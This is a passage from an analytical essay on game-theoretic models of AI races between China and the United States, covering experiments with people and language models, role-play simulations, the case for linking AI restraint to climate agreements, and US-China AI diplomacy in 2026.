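Tan puts the finish line at the centre. The first state to deploy artificial general intelligence wins nearly everything, and a failed deployment ruins both states equally. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is safe, and D the damage each state suffers if it is not. If the loser gets nothing from a safe system, the two payoffs are:

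- **Deploying first:** πV − (1−π)D − I
- **Letting the rival deploy:** −(1−π)D

The expected damage (1−π)D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares them. A state deploys if πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

With V = 4, I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 20, the state's expected payoff is −1.8 if it deploys first and −4 if its rival does. The state therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. If the damage D doubles to 40, the payoffs fall to −5.8 and −8 but still differ by 2.2, so the state still deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes V for which a state deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region". It runs from 1.25 to 6.25 when D is 20, and from 1.25 to 11.25 when D is 40.

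A greater danger can speed up the race if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. The advantage of deploying first rises from 2.2 to 4.2 when D is 20, and to 6.2 when D is 40.

These results depend on Tan's assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys. If both states can wait, and that outcome is worth 0, state A should wait when it is at least 55% confident that B will too. With a worse catastrophe (D = 40), 28% is enough. A worse catastrophe does then encourage restraint, because it makes deployment by either state worse without changing the value of waiting together.

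Tan argues in defence that the race is already under way, so a state should expect its rival to keep accelerating. The same belief sustains the racing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where slowing down alone from a level start also does not reduce the danger. Tan's result therefore explains well how two states can remain trapped in a race, but it is weaker evidence that they could not agree to leave it. He also contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the fear of destruction does restrain it.

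Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's account. A leader that can see that its rival is years from deployment has time to be careful, but a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Sharing the prize would weaken that motive. In the example with D = 20, the suicide region disappears once the loser receives about 44% of the prize. A deposit that the deploying state forfeits if it skips safety certification could also work, but it would have to equal 2D to align the interests of both states. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, although a smaller deposit would still help.

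### Waiting to learn

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can benefit from waiting because they gradually learn to use a technology safely. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait. Its knowledge may improve with time, and at the highest of three levels it can deploy the technology without risk. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e, the level of enmity, is between 0 and 1.

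A laggard might be sure to lose if it waits, but have a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing if it deploys now. Deploying is then worth −0.1 − 0.7e, which is better than the −e from waiting when enmity, e, exceeds one third. A laggard with no real chance of winning gains nothing by deploying now, and one that catches up can often compete with a safer version. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a capable, hostile laggard. With milder enmity, however, the laggard waits, and the close race is more dangerous.

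Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity (e) is 0.3 and the danger is the chance of disaster each time a state deploys the most powerful version of its AI. When the danger is above about 20%, the leader and the laggard can both hold back, and they use weaker versions if the laggard catches up. When it is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. An improvement that cut the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Larger improvements reduce the overall risk. At higher enmity, smaller improvements are more likely to reduce it too, because the states are already reckless.

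A related paper, *The IAEA Solution*, models a possible remedy in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

The three main models differ most in what a player can expect if it holds back.

| Model | What may follow if a player holds back | Effect of a greater shared danger |
|---|---|---|
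| Fudenberg and Koh | The rival sees this and may hold back too | Favours pacing |
| Tan | The rival deploys | None, or a faster race if each side trusts its own safety work more |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Either side may learn to deploy safely | Can discourage use of the most powerful version |

A government can change some, but not all, of these expectations, for instance by making its progress visible. Tan's model is the closest fit if the government believes that one side will soon gain a decisive and permanent lead, while Fudenberg and Koh's is more useful if it expects several countries to have similar systems for years. Expectations may also change during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models growth in computing power, and in its baseline a proposed 36-month pause is no longer supportable after about month 19.

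### A race between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an experiment in which online volunteers played in pairs as rival companies. 340 people completed it. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each time. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

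A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The probability of this was proportional to the share of the player's choices that had been Unsafe, and reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if all of them had been. From the second round on, people in these groups chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time respectively.

Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The payoffs help explain why the higher maximum had so little effect. Over nine rounds against a rival that always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the race and, even with the 90% maximum, adds only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the expected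 payoff is 99 points.

Domingos and Han found other patterns only when they explored the data afterwards. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. In the main analysis, players who had just chosen Safe had roughly double the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had chosen Unsafe. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were about a third higher, and the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

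The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The theoretical models may be right that players who fall behind become reckless, but this experiment offers little evidence for it.

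The most relevant result for governments is probably that players copied each other, as people do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which suggests that early restraint could matter. The experiment doesn't show how people respond to a shared catastrophe, because one player's setback did not harm the other. Players also risked only a few pounds and had no advisers, voters or way to negotiate.

### A race between language models

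Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human rate at 54%, but it used a different mix of strategies. Pham and colleagues also sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

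It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Showing it the immediate consequences of each move raised its Unsafe rate from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed. Pham and colleagues did not run this full test on the seven models, so those models may not fail in the same ways.

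These results are poor evidence about how governments behave. They matter mainly to governments that might use language models to simulate a rival or advise on strategy. Two models could give opposite advice about the same race, and a plausible answer from either would not prove that it had kept track of the position.

### Simulated crises

Researchers also study AI races through role-playing games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the United States, China and leading technology companies as they compete to develop transformative AI. They can spy, regulate, make agreements and use force, so the game includes much that the mathematical models leave out.

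Companies usually raced each other and then tended to form national blocs. The losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Players found cooperation hard and usually managed it only when governments imposed it. Even after they agreed to slow down and focus on safety, deception was common. Yet good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

In the game, several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which fits a contest without a single winner better than it fits Tan's model. That may reflect the game's rules as much as the likely course of the technology. The findings are also the recollections of three facilitators, gathered through structured interviews, and the game is partly meant to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI. It can show how a plausible crisis might unfold and which moves a planner might overlook,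 but how often an event happened in the game is not an estimate of its real-world probability.

The games also raise a problem between governments and their own companies, which a two-player model cannot represent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. A government that had agreed to pace could then break its promise without knowing it, because it would learn about its own companies' new systems only after a delay, as it would with its rival's.

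## Climate and AI between the same states

Any slowdown in advanced AI would need the consent of China and the United States, which also have to deal with each other over carbon emissions. No published model appears to treat both dangers in one game. Fudenberg and Koh, for instance, study AI races alone. Zhang and colleagues' simulator of climate talks includes AI only as software that plays the negotiators. The comparison and the joint agreement below therefore combine separate models, and nobody has tested the combination.

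*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) is the closest published link between climate and AI models. It models safe and ethical AI research with a kind of game that researchers had already used for climate change and nuclear proliferation. In this game, if too few members of a group cooperate, each keeps only a share 1 − rm of its endowment, where r is the perceived risk of bad consequences and m is their perceived size.

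A modeller could add a second danger to the same endowment. Suppose failure on climate destroys 30% of it and failure on AI destroys 60% of what is left. Restraint on AI then protects 60% of the original endowment if the states have solved the climate problem, but only 42% if they have failed. In this version, as with terminal catastrophes, failing to prevent one danger weakens the reason to prevent the other.

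### How the two problems differ

| | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive states | China and the United States emit almost half the carbon, but the other half matters too | Two, for now |
| Private gain from defection | The saved cost of emission cuts, which shrinks as clean power gets cheaper | Possibly a large and lasting lead |
| Speed of feedback | Most of the harm arrives over decades | Months, sometimes less |
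| Reversibility | Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | A state can end a pause overnight, but may never recover from losing control |
| Ease of verification | Fairly easy, from fuel use and satellites | Fairly easy for the largest data centres, hard for small sites and research |
| Can a defector end the repeated game? | No | Yes, by winning dominance or causing a terminal catastrophe |

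Raising emissions is a poor way to punish a breach of an AI agreement because climate damage is slow. If A responds to a breach by B by burning more coal, most of the damage reaches B decades later. It also harms A and nearly 200 countries that had no part in the dispute. At a discount factor of 0.95 a year, harm that arrives in 20 years counts for only 36% as much as the same harm today, so the threat may do little to deter a state tempted to break the agreement.

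### Electricity, coal and what AI might save

The two problems also affect each other physically, because data centres use a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of global electricity consumption, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. The United States used 45% of the 2024 total and China 25%. These figures include data centre use unrelated to AI, such as streaming films and storing company records.

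Generating that electricity released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In the agency's main scenario, this rises to around 300 million tonnes by 2035, and in its fastest-growth scenario to about 500 million. Even 500 million tonnes is a small part of the world's energy emissions, which are in the tens of billions of tonnes. The strain is much greater in some places, though. The agency expected data centres to account for almost half the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030.

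In the emissions game from the first section, where T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, extra demand for power raises the cost of cutting emissions. If the cost rises by 0.2, R falls to 2.8 and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If the cost rises by 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.6. The increase will probably be larger for the United States than for China, in which case the climate agreement would stop being worth keeping for the United States first.

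AI could also make emission cuts cheaper. The same agency report estimated that if industries widely adopted existing AI applications, the savings in 2035 would equal about 5% of energy-related emissions, several times what data centres would emit in its main scenario. It added that nothing currently ensures such adoption. *Green and intelligent* (Stern and colleagues, 2025) was more optimistic, estimating savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from power, food and road transport, compared with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of extra emissions from AI and data centres.

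Measured savings are far smaller than billions of tonnes. In a trial reported in 2023, Google and American Airlines used AI to predict where planes would leave contrails, the streaks of cloud that trap heat. Pilots on 70 flights changed altitude to avoid those areas and produced 54% less contrail by length, which is a good result for one application.

If AI lowered the cost of restraint on climate by 0.4, R would rise to 3.4 and the threshold would fall to 0.4. The International Energy Agency's estimate rests on existing applications, which states could keep using while they slowed development of the most advanced systems. Advocates of racing would have a stronger argument that slowing AI damages the climate if the savings depended on discoveries that only future systems could make. In an AI agreement with T = 10, R = 4 and P = 1, a delay in climate benefits worth 0.4 per period would lower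 R to 3.6 and raise the threshold for restraint on AI from 0.67 to 0.71.

At the September 2026 summit where the United States and China set up an AI dialogue, China also agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Burning that much coal releases roughly 25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the effect on total emissions is probably much smaller, since China may buy less coal from other suppliers.

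### A joint agreement, worked through

Suppose A and B have the emissions game and the AI game just described. On its own, the climate agreement needs a discount factor δ of at least 2/4, or 0.5. The AI agreement needs 6/9, or 0.667, because the temptation is so large. If any breach ends both agreements, the pooled condition gives

**δ ≥ (2 + 6)/(4 + 9) = 8/13 ≈ 0.615.**

At δ = 0.63, separate agreements sustain the climate deal but not AI restraint. Keeping the AI promise is worth 10.8 to A, and breaking it is worth 11.7. Keeping the climate promise is worth 1.4 more to A than breaking it, which exceeds the 0.9 A would gain by breaking the AI promise. If the two agreements are linked, keeping both promises is worth 18.9 and breaking both is worth 18.4, so A restrains itself on AI as well.

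At δ = 0.55, the climate deal still holds on its own, since A gets 6.7 from keeping its promise and 6.2 from breaking it. But the slack is now only 0.4, and the shortfall on AI has grown to 2.3. When the deals are linked, A gets 15.6 from keeping both promises and 17.4 from breaking them. Linking the deals therefore loses a climate deal that would have survived alone, and the AI deal still fails.

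| Discount factor | Agreements that hold if separate | Agreements that hold if linked |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Neither | Neither |
| 0.5 to 0.615 | Climate only | Neither |
| 0.615 to 0.667 | Climate only | Both |
| 0.667 or more | Both | Both |

Linkage does harm over a range of discount factors more than twice as wide as the range where it helps. This matters because nobody can measure a government's discount factor to two decimal places. Although AI restraint is worth 3 per period to each state in this example and the climate deal only 2, states that insisted on linkage would lose about 0.46 per period on average if every discount factor between 0.5 and 0.667 were equally likely.

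At δ = 0.55, as in the first section's example, a 10% chance per period of a terminal AI catastrophe would end the climate deal even if AI were kept out of it. This weakens the case for separating the two issues.

The helpful range is also fragile. Here are the thresholds after several changes that the comparison of the two problems suggests.

| Change to the example | Climate alone | AI alone | Linked |
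|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| An AI breach stays hidden for two periods | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Losing climate cooperation hurts only 36% as much, because the harm comes late | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Each period brings a 10% chance that domestic politics ends the climate deal | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| The state sees no benefit in climate cuts | Never holds | 0.67 | 0.89 |

In the second row, a state that cheats on AI can wait until just before it is discovered and then cheat on climate too. Linkage still lowers the threshold for AI, but at δ = 0.63 it no longer makes restraint on AI sustainable, and it causes the climate deal to fail. In the last three rows, the linked threshold is higher than the threshold for AI alone, so linkage can only make restraint on AI harder to sustain.

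In the fourth row, a linked agreement does not help with AI once the chance of a political exit from the climate deal exceeds about 8% per period. This scenario is realistic, since the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice in ten years. In the last row, a government sees emission cuts as a cost of 2 with no benefit. Including climate then increases what it would gain by cheating but not what it would lose.

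Even a small chance of dominance is enough to stop the link with climate from sustaining cooperation on AI. Suppose a state that cheats on AI has some probability of gaining a decisive lead, after which it gets 12 per period from the two issues together, instead of the 2 it gets under mutual defection. At δ = 0.63, a probability above 3% makes cheating worthwhile despite the link. The threshold is low because the incentive to cooperate on climate is only slightly stronger than climate cooperation itself requires, which leaves little to deter cheating on AI.

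### What China and the United States have done

Real governments have punished each other on one issue for actions on another. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In response, China cancelled three channels for military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change, drug trafficking and the return of illegal immigrants. Formal climate talks resumed after the US and Chinese presidents met that November.

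The case better fits the warning about spillovers, since a dispute over one subject stopped talks on another. It was not an example of the linked Grim strategy, because neither side had broken a climate promise. The suspension was also fairly mild. China withdrew from talks with Washington but kept its own emission targets, and the United States passed the largest climate law in its history that same month. Such a mild punishment may not deter a government from doing anything it really wants to do.

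The threat relied on the American government caring about climate talks, as Joe Biden's did. It would matter very little to an administration that has left the Paris Agreement. Climate can supply slack only when both states value cooperating on it.

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, ran into a dispute over AI itself. American officials raised China's misuse of the technology, while Chinese officials objected to American restrictions, which by then included export controls on advanced AI chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round during Biden's presidency.

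The dispute over chips is hard to set aside because chips affect the chance that either state gains a decisive lead in AI. Relaxing US export controls would reassure China about safety talks but might make the United States less willing to hold back on AI development. Keeping them gives China reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to preserve an American lead.

In May 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing to renew their talks on AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who said the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Such insight may help negotiators judge how much restraint to expect, but the risk of revealing it also explains why a rival might hesitate to speak openly. In some race models, a state becomes more reckless when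 it learns that the other side is close.

This time the negotiators separated AI safety from chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, and the discussion excluded export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The separation was only partial, because the AI talks were part of wider consultations on trade and the economy (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

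Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next meeting by November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. At the time, President Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI, a contrast Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

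The September agreement did not require either side to slow down. It resembles the stag hunt more than the AI game in the worked example, since each side presumably wants to know if the other has lost control of a dangerous system. Each side has some temptation to stay silent, because a warning may reveal a weakness or a secret project. But the gain from silence looks much smaller than the gain from racing while a rival holds back, so a warning channel probably doesn't need the support of a climate agreement.

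Incident reporting needs rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed much the same gaps as work for the November dialogue: shared definitions of serious risk and loss of control, deadlines for reporting, and agreement on what would happen if a state failed to report. The last item is the closest either side seems to have come to discussing a punishment.

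### The November meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Bessent had said that the two countries would use a dialogue there to share methods of testing AI and create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he instead came back describing an agreement between the two presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

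That principle goes further than the statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But there is no published way to verify compliance with it. Even inspecting every missile would not show whether an officer or a program had chosen the target.

China's account was vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The report praised cooperation on drugs and on returning illegal immigrants, both of which China had suspended in 2022, but did not mention climate. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported such an agreement, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks described it as "minimum guardrails".

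It is less clear whether the separate AI dialogue met. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a 24 November commentary for the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the round as scheduled for that month. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned the round in describing the leaders' achievements, and neither reported that the incident channel was working. The leaders' exchange produced a principle about military AI, but the more technical work promised in September had no visible result by then.

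Abiri argued that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such a requirement would be closer than an incident channel to the restraint in the models. It would take companies time to meet, and each government would have to trust the other to enforce it.

In the same week as the summit, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The agreement on military AI went ahead anyway, and Bessent said competition for leadership in AI would not affect it. This is decent evidence that the two governments can protect a small safety agreement from a serious dispute over related technology, at least for a few days. An agreement that required larger concessions would be a harder test. Ng (2026)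 described the arguments over AI chips and export controls as unresolved in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Linking the issues or keeping them apart

The best argument for linking agreements is that AI restraint may be impossible unless it is tied to agreements that have stronger deterrents than they need. Linkage could also let China and the United States trade concessions. China emits far more carbon and the United States has the strongest AI companies, so the United States might offer to slow AI development in return for deeper cuts in Chinese emissions.

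That bargain requires an American government that wants the cuts, but in 2026 the United States was asking China to buy American coal. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reported that Bessent listed the coal purchases alongside a new AI dialogue in a speech before the Shenzhen meeting. If negotiators tied AI safety to that trade, China would have a reason to import coal to keep the talks going, so the linkage could strengthen an AI agreement while making the climate problem worse.

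The case for separation rests partly on what happened in 2022. Taiwan came up again in Shenzhen, where Xi warned the United States not to disrupt relations. If an AI incident channel depended on good relations over Taiwan, it might close in the kind of crisis where both sides would most need it. Laboratory tests of linkage offer little reassurance, because the students in them often punished across games without raising cooperation overall.

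The climate agreement also has many more members than any likely AI agreement. A European or Indian government has no say in whether the United States keeps a promise about AI, but would suffer if China responded to a broken promise by weakening its emission cuts. In the narrow range where linkage sustains AI restraint, that restraint would fail if the climate agreement ended for an unrelated reason, even if the treaty described the two as separate.

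Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room for the US and China to cooperate on shared weaknesses, such as cybersecurity, despite their mistrust. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, urged the two governments to develop a habit of talking before an emergency. Both ideas involve modest agreements that each side has its own reasons to keep and can begin without putting anything else at risk.

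The two governments could also share information across the issues without linking the punishments. Meters that record a data centre's electricity use would help inspectors estimate both its emissions and the amount of computing it could do. In the table of thresholds, linking AI to climate lowers the discount factor needed for AI restraint from 0.82 to 0.76 when a breach stays hidden for two periods. Detecting the breach after one period lowers it to 0.67 without tying the climate agreement to AI.
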